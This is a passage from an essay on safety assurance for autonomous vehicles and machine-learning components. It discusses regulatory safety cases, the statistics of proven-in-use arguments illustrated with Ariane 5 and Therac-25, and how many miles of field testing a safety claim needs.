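Zhao and colleagues run into the same difficulty with tests. They let each test stand for a small region of similar scenarios and define a simple measure of coverage:

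$$r = \frac{N_{\mathrm{sv}}}{N_{\mathrm{ODD}}}$$

Here $N_{\mathrm{sv}}$ is the number of different tests that the car has passed safely, and $N_{\mathrm{ODD}}$ is the minimum number needed to cover the operational design domain. The approving authority chooses how high $r$ must be. But $N_{\mathrm{ODD}}$ depends on how large a region one test can represent. Suppose a car has passed one test in every region, so that $r$ is 100 per cent. If an expert decides that the regions should be half as wide in speed, distance and brightness, there are eight times as many, and $r$ falls to 12.5 per cent even though the car is the same. Zhao and colleagues say that they "optimistically assume" that someone has settled how much a single scenario represents.

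The team could try measuring the detector's performance instead of counting. It might train on half the data, then on all of it, and find that the error rate hardly improves. This is good evidence that more data of the same kind would not help much. But the team would learn nothing about kinds of data it never collected, and test images from the same cameras and streets will usually have the same gaps.

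A small experiment shows how hard such gaps are to anticipate. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) ran a self-driving golf cart on rollers in a laboratory, facing a panel printed with the back of a car. The detector often labelled the whole panel a "bed". They think the most likely cause is that the training images showed objects in different surroundings, whereas the printed car had blank white space around it. A data set with cars of every make and colour at every distance would have looked complete, because few people would think to list backgrounds.

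Although a road vehicle's ODD need not include printed panels, the finding is hard to dismiss because real cars in fog or heavy snow also have little but white around them. Bloomfield and colleagues considered removing "bed" from the detector's possible labels and using the next most likely one, which was often "car". This would probably have made the cart stop more reliably in the laboratory, but it would have left the network's weights unchanged and would not have shown which other backgrounds cause misclassifications.

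The requirement is still worth writing. To write it, the team has to list the properties it considers important, and an assessor who reads the list may notice that it omits high-visibility clothing. The team can then replace part of the vague requirement with something it can check, such as a minimum number of images of road workers in each kind of light. The team can count those images, but whether the list is long enough remains a matter of judgement, supported by accident records, expert review and whatever the vehicle encounters later.

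### Aviation's narrower first step

DO-178C fits learned components poorly because it has engineers test code against detailed requirements, and a neural network's weights have none. Engineers can still use the standard for the program that runs the network, and can show that the program on the aircraft reproduces the network they trained. They need some other way to show that the trained network is right.

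The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, calls its approach to machine learning "learning assurance". The manufacturer defines the conditions in which the learned part will operate, shows that the data are complete and representative for those conditions, and verifies the model after training and again after installing it on the target computer. Claims that the data are complete raise the same questions here as they do for cars. EASA's guidance of March 2024 covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. In November 2025 the agency proposed formal provisions based on this work and limited to the same kinds of AI.

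SAE and EUROCAE, which write many of aviation's technical standards, have been working on a joint process standard for machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324. It was still a draft in 2025. Its first version covers models trained on labelled data and frozen before use, which excludes systems that keep learning in flight.

Aviation is moving more slowly than the car industry, but it is first trying out its methods on functions where a pilot or controller can still notice a mistake. This lets it gather experience before anyone relies on them alone. Robotaxi companies removed the driver before the corresponding standards had any track record.

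### How regulators use safety cases and driving tests

On 24 June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted two matching sets of rules for automated driving. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) records that the United States voted in favour, along with China, Japan and Europe. The two sets of rules have different legal effects:

- Global Technical Regulation 26 does not bind manufacturers directly. As NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains, each participating country is expected to start bringing all or part of it into national law, or to notify the forum why it cannot.
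- UN Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority approves a type of vehicle before it goes on sale. It was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the text on 30 July, and it takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object.

Under these rules, a manufacturer needs an audited safety management system, credible test methods, a valid safety case and a plan for monitoring its cars in service. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that the system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says the draft emphasised the safety case instead of a single "bright-line performance metric". According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's co-chair of the drafting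 group similarly said that the rules rely less on strict tests with pass marks than on the safety case, safety management and monitoring.

An approval under Regulation 185 will therefore depend heavily on how an authority reads a safety case. The authorities have begun to discuss this, and GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists a guidance document on evidence and the structure of safety cases that went to the forum's November session. In a paper of September 2026 listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the United Kingdom identified requirements in the regulation that have no matching assessment provision, and assessment provisions that have no matching requirement. Japan raised the concern that investigators may be unable to find the root cause of a crash involving an end-to-end system, in which one AI model handles everything from perception to decisions.

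The Netherlands has proposed an AI management system for manufacturers. It would govern data, training and updates through company procedures, without separate AI tests for each product or a new approval for each updated model. That would make frequent updates practical. It would also extend the reliance on process evidence to the AI component, where such evidence is weakest, since a well-managed team can still train a network that fails to detect road workers.

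Other jurisdictions combine tests and documents. The EU's existing rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, require performance tests and also require the manufacturer to demonstrate that the system is free of unreasonable risk. China has published a mandatory national standard, GB 44721:2026. GlobalAutoRegs reports that it will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. China's representative had told the UN forum in January that the national rules would build on the global text and add more detailed provisions.

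NHTSA is instead developing performance requirements for automated driving. It announced the work on 10 March 2026 and expects it to lead to one or more Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. By law, such a standard must be practicable and stated in objective terms. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that Jonathan Morrison, the head of the agency, told Bloomberg that a manufacturer should be able to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle complies. A safety case would be difficult to fit into such a standard because competent assessors can disagree about whether its argument is convincing.

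The agency plans to identify "behavioral competencies" and test them. According to the entry published by the Office of Management and Budget, the tests should be "objective, practicable, and repeatable", and a first request for public comment was scheduled for October 2026. Recent incidents suggest some competencies to test. Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator in the United States, recalled thousands of vehicles after some drove through construction zones at speed, and its cars repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses.

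Unlike a safety case, a test of this kind shows directly whether the car stops for the school bus, however persuasive its maker's documents are. But a repeatable test uses much the same bus, lights and distances each time, and developers will know them in advance, so they can train the system until it passes. A pass would then be weak evidence that the car would stop for a bus with a broken light, half hidden behind a lorry. Varying the details would make the test more informative but harder to repeat exactly, and would give manufacturers less of the certainty that Morrison wants them to have.

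The United States may eventually have both kinds of evidence, though only one would be compulsory. With *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment*, NHTSA has begun replacing its voluntary 2017 guidance chapter by chapter. GlobalAutoRegs lists safety cases and safety management among the possible chapters, and the comment period closes at the end of July 2027.

### Conformance without a track record

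Older process standards also rest partly on judgement, but aircraft developed under DO-178C and its predecessors have flown for decades with few disasters caused by software. The standards for machine learning have no comparable record, since ISO/PAS 8800 is two years old and Regulation 185 has yet to take effect. When a company argues "we followed the standard, so the car is safe enough", it relies on a form of argument that long experience has made credible for the older standards but not yet for the new ones.

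Time alone may not solve this problem, because driving software changes much faster than airliners do. Within a few years it has moved from separate perception and planning modules towards end-to-end models, and Japan's paper shows that regulators are still working out what to require of those models. Companies may have moved on to a different design by the time a standard has built up a good record.

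Defenders of the new standards can reply that a safety case does not need to rely so heavily on a standard's track record. UL 4600 requires a company to state its safety claims and justify them for its own vehicle, which exposes weak points that a checklist of procedures could hide. If the developers of a pedestrian detector have images of only three people, they have to explain why three are enough. An assessor can reject that explanation without waiting twenty years to see how the standard performs. For a new technology, this is an improvement on checking off techniques that experts chose for a different one.

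It works only if the assessor has the access, the expertise and the authority to refuse. Wagner and Carlan observe that regulators often receive "incomplete and optimistic views of risk", and outsiders may receive nothing, as Tesla's confidential answers about the Cybercab illustrate. A company can also disclose only the gaps it knows about. Before the golf cart encountered the printed panel, an honest list of weaknesses in the training data would probably not have included white backgrounds. UL 4600 and the UN rules both require monitoring of vehicles in service, which is meant to catch such omissions, but only after the cars are on the road.

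## Arguing that a component is proven in use

In a proven-in-use argument, developers claim that a component is safe enough because its service record shows few enough dangerous failures. The argument is appealing because a part that has worked in millions of cars for years seems safer than a new one, whatever standard its developers followed. Engineers first used it to justify including existing components in systems built under newer standards, such as chemical plants under IEC 61508. It is also attractive for learned components because people can count a network's failures without having a specification or understanding its weights.

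Field testing also involves counting failures in the real world, but developers choose the routes, vehicles and measurements to test one particular system. A service record comes from ordinary use, often in a different product, and companies usually collect it for other purposes, such as handling warranty claims. It can be far longer than any test campaign, but its gaps are harder to identify.

The argument has four premises:

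1. The component is the same as the one that earned the record.
2. The new use resembles the old one.
3. People noticed and reported the component's failures.
4. The component ran for long enough.

### How many hours the standards require

To count as proven in use at ASIL D, a component must have an incident rate below one per billion hours, according to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018). A billion hours without an incident could be luck, so the standards require more hours than the rate alone suggests. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, a chip maker's guide to the arithmetic, explains that ISO 26262 uses a confidence level of 70 per cent, while IEC 61508 uses 95 or 99 per cent. If the record contains no failures, engineers multiply the target time between failures by about 1.2, 3 or 4.6:

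| Failure rate to rule out | Hours at 70% confidence | Hours at 95% | Hours at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million hours | 12 million | 30 million | 46 million |
| 1 in 100 million hours | 120 million | 300 million | 460 million |
| 1 in a billion hours | 1.2 billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion |

ASIL D therefore requires about 1.2 billion failure-free hours. The 70 per cent confidence level is fairly lenient, because a component that fails once per billion hours on average still has a 30 per cent chance of running for 1.2 billion hours without a failure.

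The thresholds in IEC 61508 are less clear-cut because each SIL covers a tenfold range of failure rates. Thirty million failure-free hours rule out a rate of one failure in 10 million hours, which is the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) uses the lenient end of each range, so 30 million hours are enough for SIL 3. Analog Devices uses the strict end, so the same hours support only SIL 2. IEC's specification for reusing existing software, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016), covers proven-in-use claims only at SIL 1 and SIL 2.

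The European railway standard EN 50129 recommends far less for SIL 3 and SIL 4, suggesting a million operating hours and at least two years of experience, according to *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015). At 95 per cent confidence, a million failure-free hours show only that the failure rate is below about one per 330,000 hours, which is in the range for SIL 1. The standard also recommends a safety analysis and records of even minor changes, and these would have to provide most of the support for a claim of SIL 4.

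The ASIL D threshold is realistic for mass-produced parts. A million private cars, each driven for 400 hours a year, accumulate 1.2 billion hours in three years. A fleet of 3,000 robotaxis, each operating for 5,000 hours a year, or nearly 14 hours a day, needs eighty years to accumulate as many. A robotaxi company therefore has a strong incentive to use a component from private cars and rely on the component's service record in those cars.

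The company first has to count the hours in which the component was operating, not calendar hours. Cars are parked most of the time, and a million of them accumulate 1.2 billion calendar hours in about seven weeks. Some of the parts a supplier has shipped may be in storage as spares. For a function that rarely acts, even driving hours can mislead. If an emergency brake never engages during 10,000 hours of uneventful driving, this shows that it doesn't brake without reason, but not that it would brake for a pedestrian. For such functions IEC 61508 counts demands, which are occasions when the function had to act. Showing at 95 per cent confidence that the brake fails less than once in 10,000 emergencies takes 30,000 emergencies without a failure.

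### When a changed component keeps its record

The definitions in ISO 26262 (*Road vehicles — Functional safety*, 2018) require a component to be identical to one already in service or to have "a very high degree of commonality" with it. The same requirement applies to the conditions of use. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) interprets the safety standards more strictly, as requiring exactly the same compiled software and processor chip. Schäbe and Braband likewise hold that fixing a bug usually turns a component into a different one.

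This creates a perverse incentive to leave faults alone, because a company that repairs one loses its record. Engineers may be tempted to call the repair small and keep adding to the old record. Koopman and colleagues call this the "small" change fallacy. The number of altered lines is a poor guide to the effect of a change, because one bad line can cause a catastrophic failure, and in tightly connected software a change in one module can affect many others. Koopman and colleagues also point out that NHTSA's 2016 policy on automated vehicles asked for a new safety assessment only after significant changes, which implicitly exempted small ones.

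Some changes are harmless. If engineers correct a spelling mistake on a passenger display, and the display cannot affect the brakes, the brakes' operating record should still count as evidence. But the engineers have to show that the display cannot affect the brakes, and the source code alone is generally not enough to do so. Statistical methods can also transfer some credit from an old version to a new one. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, cite work that does this by assuming that the change was an improvement. They restrict their own results to periods between significant updates, and they count further training of a classifier as a significant update.

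A careful analysis of a change to conventional code can sometimes justify assuming that the change is an improvement. This assumption is much harder to justify after retraining a neural network, because retraining can alter the network's response to any input. Developers can run the new network on recorded drives and show that it makes fewer mistakes overall, but an average can hide a new weakness, as it did with SMIRK and construction workers.

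Suppose 3,000 robotaxis receive a retrained network every three months. Each version accumulates 3.75 million hours before the next one replaces it, about 0.3 per cent of the ASIL D threshold. Reaching the threshold in three months would take 960,000 robotaxis. Adding up the hours of all the versions gives a large total, but no single network was in use for that long.

A company might reply that the program has stayed the same and only its data have changed. Network weights seem to fit ISO's definition of calibration data, which are parameter values that engineers apply after building the software, such as an engine's idling speed. However, engineers can predict and measure the effects of a slightly higher idling speed, whereas new weights can change which objects the car recognises.

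A component bought from an outside supplier may differ from the one with the service record in ways that are not obvious. A radar may have worked well for years in driver-assistance systems, but suppliers typically customise such parts for each car maker, so the radar in a robotaxi may be different even if it has the same name in the catalogue. The supplier may also have changed its own sources, its manufacturing quality may have declined, or the part may be counterfeit.

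Koopman and colleagues have seen safety arguments that relied mainly on a manufacturer's reputation for other products. They have also seen engineers argue that a technology is "well understood" and needs no special attention, even though a different team had written a completely new implementation. A good reputation is a sensible reason to shortlist a supplier, but the buyer still needs design information. An independent evaluation of the part's development also helps, especially when the supplier won't release that information.

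### Ariane 5 and a record from different conditions

Software fails when it receives an input that exposes a fault, so its failure rate depends on how often such inputs occur. Ladkin and Littlewood therefore insist that the mix of inputs be identical in the old and new uses. In one of their examples, a particular combination of inputs switches the software into a hidden maintenance mode. That combination never occurs in the first application, where the software has a perfect record. The second application has the same inputs, except that the combination occasionally occurs, and each time the software stops doing its job.

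Schäbe and Braband require only that the environments be similar and representative, and that the statistical assumptions hold approximately. If the inputs had to be strictly identical, hardly any record would be usable, since even the same car on the same roads meets different traffic next year. But overall similarity is not enough, as the maintenance mode shows. Engineers also have to work out whether any specific difference between the two uses could cause a failure.

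Nobody did this adequately for the first flight of Ariane 5, Europe's new heavy rocket, on 4 June 1996. Its inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement, was practically the same as Ariane 4's, particularly in its software. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss of the rocket to a function that served no purpose on Ariane 5.

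Before launch, this function aligned the measuring platform. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, because a countdown might halt in its last few seconds and repeating the whole alignment would take 45 minutes or more. Ariane 4 used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need it, but the engineers kept it so that the two systems would have the same software. The board presumed that they had thought it unwise to change software that worked well.

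While it ran, the function calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity, which the program converted into a format with a maximum of 32,767. An earlier analysis had found seven variables that might cause an error in such operations. The engineers protected four and left three unprotected, including this one, to keep the computer's workload below 80 per cent. They reasoned that the three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. On Ariane 4 the number could not reach the limit during those 40 seconds, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

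The rocket was lost within about three seconds:

1. At 36.7 seconds after the start of the ignition sequence, the number exceeded the limit in the backup unit. The specification told the computer to shut down after any such error, so it did.
2. About 0.05 seconds later, the active unit, which ran identical software, shut down for the same reason.
3. The active unit sent out a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer interpreted as flight data.
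4. The main computer swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.
5. At 39 seconds the rocket, now at more than 20 degrees to the airflow, began to break up, and its self-destruct system triggered.

The backup would have helped against the random hardware failures the designers had in mind, but it could not help against a fault that both units shared.

The engineers had several chances to find the fault. The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's requirements, so no one tested the unit against that trajectory. In 1992 they also decided to exclude the real units from simulations of the whole flight, partly because they considered the units fully qualified. The board found the reasons technically valid but saw a "definite risk" in assuming that previous use on Ariane 4 had validated the equipment. Simulations run after the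 accident with the real software and trajectory reproduced the failure.

Schäbe and Braband note that Ariane 4's 116 flights, assumed to last an hour each, provided far too few hours to support any integrity level. But a longer record would not have revealed the problem, because Ariane 4 could have flown ten thousand times without the number reaching its limit.

The board recommended that engineers identify every assumption in the software about the values it receives, and check each against the equipment's restrictions on use. This is practical for a navigation unit with seven doubtful variables, but it achieves little for a neural network that processes camera images. Pixel brightness is between 0 and 255 in any city, so all the inputs from a new city pass a range check, even if that city has trams, which the network has never encountered. Engineers can instead try to detect unfamiliar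 images or restrict where the vehicle operates, but they will not always know which differences affect the network's performance.

Even conventional software can depend on its surroundings in ways its developers don't know about. Ladkin and Littlewood describe assessors who were told that a program did not use satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly. A long record of use in places with good reception would not have revealed this dependence.

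A failure-free record can also be misleading if conditions stayed the same for too long. Salako and Muhammad modelled an assessor who is not certain that the software's successive decisions are independent. As failure-free decisions accumulated, the confidence the assessor could justify in the worst case first rose and then fell towards zero. A very long run without failures may mean that the software is reliable, or that it has operated only in easy conditions, as a fleet might during a long dry season.

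### Therac-25 and failures missing from the record

Ladkin and Littlewood require that every failure be detected, including harmless ones. Suppose a sensor in a chemical plant briefly reports a false spike in temperature, and the relief valve that should open stays shut. Nobody is hurt because the temperature never rose, but the valve would also have stayed shut in a real emergency. If the plant's staff record only accidents, the valve's record will omit this failure.

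Failures go unrecorded for ordinary reasons. Reporting takes time, and people see little point in it when a backup has kept the machine running. A software fault may disappear after a restart and be impossible to reproduce. Managers may also have a financial interest in blaming an accident on the operator. Koopman and colleagues describe a cycle that can continue indefinitely, in which investigators clear a component because it has never caused an accident, then use its clean record to clear it again after the next one.

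Under ISO 26262's formula, one failure raises the ASIL D requirement from 1.2 billion hours to about 2.4 billion. A component that failed once in 1.2 billion hours should therefore not qualify, but it will if no one reports the failure.

Missing reports are especially dangerous when engineers use the record to justify removing a backup. The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. Its predecessor, the Therac-20, had hardware interlocks that physically prevented treatment when the machine was set up dangerously. The designers of the Therac-25 reused some of the older software and relied on software instead of interlocks for some of this protection. One of the faults behind the overdoses was also present in the Therac-20, but the interlocks had kept it from hurting anyone. Koopman and colleagues warn that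 if nobody reports the times interlocks prevent harm, the software appears safe without them.

The faults were hard to notice. Schäbe and Braband describe one that appeared only when the operator entered an unusual sequence of keystrokes within eight seconds. Operators needed practice to type that fast, so the machine became more dangerous as they became more skilled. The second fault was in a variable that determined whether the program ran a safety check. The program added one to the variable each time instead of setting it to a fixed value, so the variable occasionally overflowed to zero and the program skipped the check.

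Schäbe and Braband also estimate that, on the day before the first incident, a proven-in-use claim could have rested on about 50,000 flawless hours, against the 300,000 they give for SIL 1, the lowest level. The estimate relies on assumed usage figures for the eleven machines and generously counts each treatment as an hour. Applied properly, the threshold would have ruled out the claim even though the record appeared spotless.

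A record can also be too coarse if it counts failures without distinguishing their types. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that repeatedly decides whether a driverless car's planned manoeuvre may go ahead. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by letting a dangerous manoeuvre through. In one of their calculations, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake. An assessor who knows only that it failed once might ask for roughly ten billion more correct decisions before trusting it as much as they did before the mistake, while one who takes the type of failure into account might need about ten trillion. On weaker assumptions about what the monitor's designers can achieve, no number would be enough.

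These figures are illustrative and deliberately pessimistic, but they show that an assessor can interpret incomplete data cautiously and still be too optimistic. Better data are also hard to obtain. If the monitor brakes and no accident follows, that does not show that braking was necessary. Engineers have to reconstruct what the car and the people around it would have done if the monitor had not braked.

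### What human drivers keep out of the record

Even a complete and accurate record may leave out the situations that matter most for an autonomous system, because human drivers avoided them. Koopman and colleagues call this the human filter pitfall. Their hypothetical example is an automatic emergency brake that works poorly when an obstacle appears in a tight bend. If drivers usually slow down for such bends, the brake rarely has to act there, and its weakness does not show up in the data.

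Now suppose a company installs the brake in a driverless car that takes bends as fast as its tyres allow, even when it cannot see far enough ahead to stop. The brake and the roads are the same and every past failure was recorded, but the new car relies on the brake in situations that human drivers avoided by slowing down. The company can fix this particular problem by making the car slow down too, but it first has to realise that drivers were doing this.

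Crash statistics have a similar gap. They show when and where people tend to crash, such as when they are tired or at junctions, and developers sometimes use them to choose what an autonomous car must handle. A car could pass every test chosen this way and still fail in situations that people handle easily. Hardly anyone crashes because they mistake a picture of a cyclist on the back of a bus for a real cyclist, so crash records give developers no reason to test for that mistake.

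A company can partly solve this problem by running its software silently in cars that people drive and comparing its decisions with theirs. This would reveal mistakes in situations that drivers handle easily, including the bus. The company would still learn little about the tight bend, because the driver slows down and the software never encounters the bend at the higher speed.

Human operators can also make a component look worse than it is. Its service record may include failures that occurred only because someone pressed the wrong pedal, and those may not recur in a driverless car. Engineers can identify these failures from the reports, but they have no reports of the situations that drivers avoided.

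### A frozen component in a matching environment

The proven-in-use argument is strongest when a company leaves a component unchanged, records every failure and keeps using the component under the same conditions. A brake controller from a mass-produced car can come close to this. If a robotaxi is built on the same car model, with the same controller and software, the company can compare its temperatures, loads, speeds and braking frequency with those in private cars. It can then test the controller under any conditions that differ, such as the much longer working day. The record is good evidence that the brakes respond when commanded, but it does not show that the robotaxi brakes at the right moment.

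A learned component could meet the same conditions in principle. Suppose a network that reads speed limit signs has run unchanged in a million private cars for three years, and a company installs it in a robotaxi based on the same car, with the same camera in the same position and on the same country's roads. The network has enough hours of use, and the conditions match closely. But many errors may go unreported, because a driver who sees the wrong limit on the dashboard will usually ignore it. If the manufacturer had automatically compared each reading with a reliable map, most of the errors would be on record and the argument could be sound.

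For such cases, *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* is right to accept proven-in-use arguments for learned components. It adds that the conditions can prevent developers from rapidly improving a network by retraining it or moving it to new chips. Developers most need that freedom for the networks that perceive traffic and choose manoeuvres. A company that discovers its cars do not recognise a certain kind of road worker should not leave the network unchanged for years to preserve its record in use.

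Even if the network is frozen, the roads keep changing. A brake controller is largely unaffected when electric scooters become popular, but a network trained before they appeared may not recognise them. The company would have to monitor changes in traffic as well as failures, and stop relying on the old record when the changes became important. A learned component is therefore most likely to qualify as proven in use if its task is narrow, its surroundings are stable and its output can be checked independently.

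Companies can also build up a record by running a new component alongside a temporary backup and removing the backup once the component has proved itself. In driverless cars, the backup is usually a safety driver. The Therac-25 shows that the company has to record every time the backup intervenes and treat each intervention as a possible failure of the new component.

A shorter record can support a more modest claim. At ISO 26262's confidence level, the 3.75 million failure-free hours of one robotaxi network would show that failures are rarer than about one in three million hours, if conditions stay the same and the company detects every failure. Ladkin and Littlewood note that service history alone is rarely enough for critical software, and that assessors usually also need to know how the software works inside. Little of that knowledge is available for a neural network, so its safety case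 would have to rely more on its service record than a conventional component's does.

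## How much field testing a safety claim needs

In a field-testing argument, a company drives its own system on real roads until the record is long enough to support a claim about how rarely the system fails. This avoids some of the doubts that arise when the record comes from another product. The rarer the failures must be, the farther the company must drive, and the distance needed to support a claim about deaths is very long.

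### From a failure rate to a number of miles

Suppose a car is involved in one death every $M$ miles on average, and the risk is the same in every mile. The rate is then $\lambda = 1/M$ per mile, and the chance of driving one mile without a death is $1-\lambda$. Over $n$ miles these chances multiply:

$$P(\text{no death in } n \text{ miles}) = (1-\lambda)^n \approx e^{-\lambda n}$$

A dangerous car can pass a test by luck. If its failure rate is $\lambda$, the chance that it gets through a test of length $n$ without a failure is $e^{-\lambda n}$. That chance falls to 5 per cent when $\lambda n$ reaches 2.996, so testers need to drive without a failure for about three times the average interval between failures they want to claim. The same equation gives the factors of 1.2 and 4.6 that engineers use for proven-in-use claims at 70 and 99 per cent confidence.

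A result at 95 per cent confidence means that a car worse than the target would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of such a clean record. The chance that the car meets the target need not be 95 per cent, because it also depends on what people had reason to believe about the car before the test.

If $r$ deaths occur, the testers have to drive far enough that a car at the target rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of $r$ deaths or fewer. The chi-square distribution, which statisticians have tabulated, gives the answer for any confidence level $C$:

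$$\text{required miles} = \frac{\chi^2(C,\ 2r+2)}{2} \times M$$

The blog that carries *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* applies this formula to the 2016 US death rate of 1.18 per 100 million vehicle miles, or one death per 85 million miles. The first three rows below are the published example, and the last row applies the formula to ten deaths.

| Deaths during the test | Multiple of the target interval | Required miles | Miles per death in the test |
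|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 255 million | – |
| 1 | 4.7 | 403 million | 403 million |
| 2 | 6.3 | 535 million | 268 million |
| 10 | 17.0 | 1.44 billion | 144 million |

A test record has to be much better than the claim it supports because a low death count may be luck. After ten deaths in testing, a company that wants to claim one death per 85 million miles still needs a record of one per 144 million.

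These figures assume that the company decides in advance how far to drive. Suppose it plans to stop at 255 million miles if nobody has died, and otherwise to continue to 403 million and then to 535 million. A car whose true rate is exactly one death per 85 million miles has three chances to pass, so it will pass about 9 per cent of the time instead of 5.

The benchmark also changes over time. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US rate since 2014 at between 1.1 and 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles, with no lasting improvement. To support the safety claim, a fleet must drive 272 million miles without a death at the lower rate, or 214 million at the higher one.

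### Matching, measuring and beating human drivers

The RAND Corporation's *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) contains the best-known calculation for driverless cars. It addresses three questions using the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and calculates how long the required driving would take 100 cars running nonstop at an average of 25 miles per hour.

| What the test has to establish | Deaths in the test | Miles | Time for 100 cars |
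|---|---|---|---|
| The car's death rate is no higher than the human rate | None | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| The car's death rate, to within 20% | About 96 | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| A car with a 20% lower death rate is better than human drivers | About 99 | 11 billion | About 500 years |

The zero-death test is comparatively short, but most acceptably safe cars would fail it. A car exactly as safe as human drivers has a 5 per cent chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. A car 20 per cent safer has a 9 per cent chance, one twice as safe has a 22 per cent chance, and even one ten times as safe would fail about a quarter of the time. The 275 million miles are therefore a lower bound on the testing needed, and are realistic only for a nearly perfect car.

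Measuring the rate takes longer because the testers must observe enough deaths to estimate it. If they expect $x$ deaths, the actual number typically varies by about $\sqrt{x}$, so the relative error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{x}$. Estimating the rate to within 20 per cent at 95 per cent confidence takes $(1.96/0.2)^2$, or about 96, deaths. Halving the error would take four times as many.

To show a modest improvement, testers have to distinguish two similar death rates. Over 275 million miles, human drivers would average 3.0 deaths and a car that is 20 per cent safer would average 2.4, a difference easily obscured by chance variation. Over 11 billion miles, the averages are about 124 and 99, and testers would detect the improvement 80 per cent of the time. Over 5 billion miles, they would detect it only half the time. If the car were just 5 per cent safer, Kalra and Paddock calculate that the test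 would take 215 billion miles.

The years in the table reflect the fleets of 2016, when Google was testing 55 cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had passed 200 million rider-only miles by February 2026. A fleet of 3,000 robotaxis, each driving 5,000 hours a year at 25 miles per hour, would cover 275 million miles in about nine months but would still need thirty years to cover 11 billion. It would also be carrying paying passengers, so the company would be collecting the evidence meant to inform its decision to deploy after it had already deployed.

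Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, objects that the billion-mile estimates from RAND, Mobileye and Volvo all use the Gaussian distribution (bell curve). The bell curve fits very small counts poorly, and Kalra and Paddock recommend it only for more than 30 failures. But both of their billion-mile estimates involve nearly 100 deaths, and their 275-million-mile figure does not use the bell curve. Young concludes that millions of miles are typically enough to validate a "Vision Zero" criterion for fatal crashes, although validation in Sweden, where fatal crashes are already very rare, would take 1.9 billion. But a few million miles without a death cannot support a strong safety claim by themselves, because average American drivers would complete ten million miles without a death about 90 per cent of the time.

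### Why testing cannot reach aviation's failure rates

At 25 miles per hour, the 2013 death rate for human driving is one in about 3.7 million hours. The guidance for critical aircraft systems allows one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, which is about 270 times stricter. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is not excessive. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in a given system over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

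In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test a life-critical system. They assumed a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, or one failure in ten billion hours. A single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing once, and 10,000 copies running together would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure. Such systems are usually too expensive to test more than ten copies. One failure would also be too few for a reliable estimate.

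Extrapolating from early tests may not save engineers enough time to make testing practical. A reliability growth model projects how much less often a program will fail as they find and remove bugs. Butler and Finelli applied this approach to data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability fell from 98 per cent per input to less than 0.1 per cent as the programmers removed bugs. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target. At ten inputs per second, the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

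The trend slows because frequent faults show up first and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini illustrate this with a command and control system. After 40 failures, its total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

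They also asked what an observer with no prior knowledge should conclude from a period $t_0$ without failures. On their assumptions, the chance of a further period $t$ without a failure is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

To an observer without strong prior beliefs, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and a 1 in 11 chance of running for another 10,000. The observer would have to watch a billion hours without failure to expect an even chance of a billion more. Strong prior beliefs can shorten the test, but then most of the confidence comes from those beliefs.

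*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at SIL 4, even though the standard recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

The highest software reliability that anyone can validate depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing someone is willing to pay for, as Littlewood and Strigini explain in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They reject other writers' reading of their work as setting a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. Faster computers have made very long simulated tests practical, but doubts about whether those tests are trustworthy now matter more than the shortage of test hours.

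### Four premises behind the mileage

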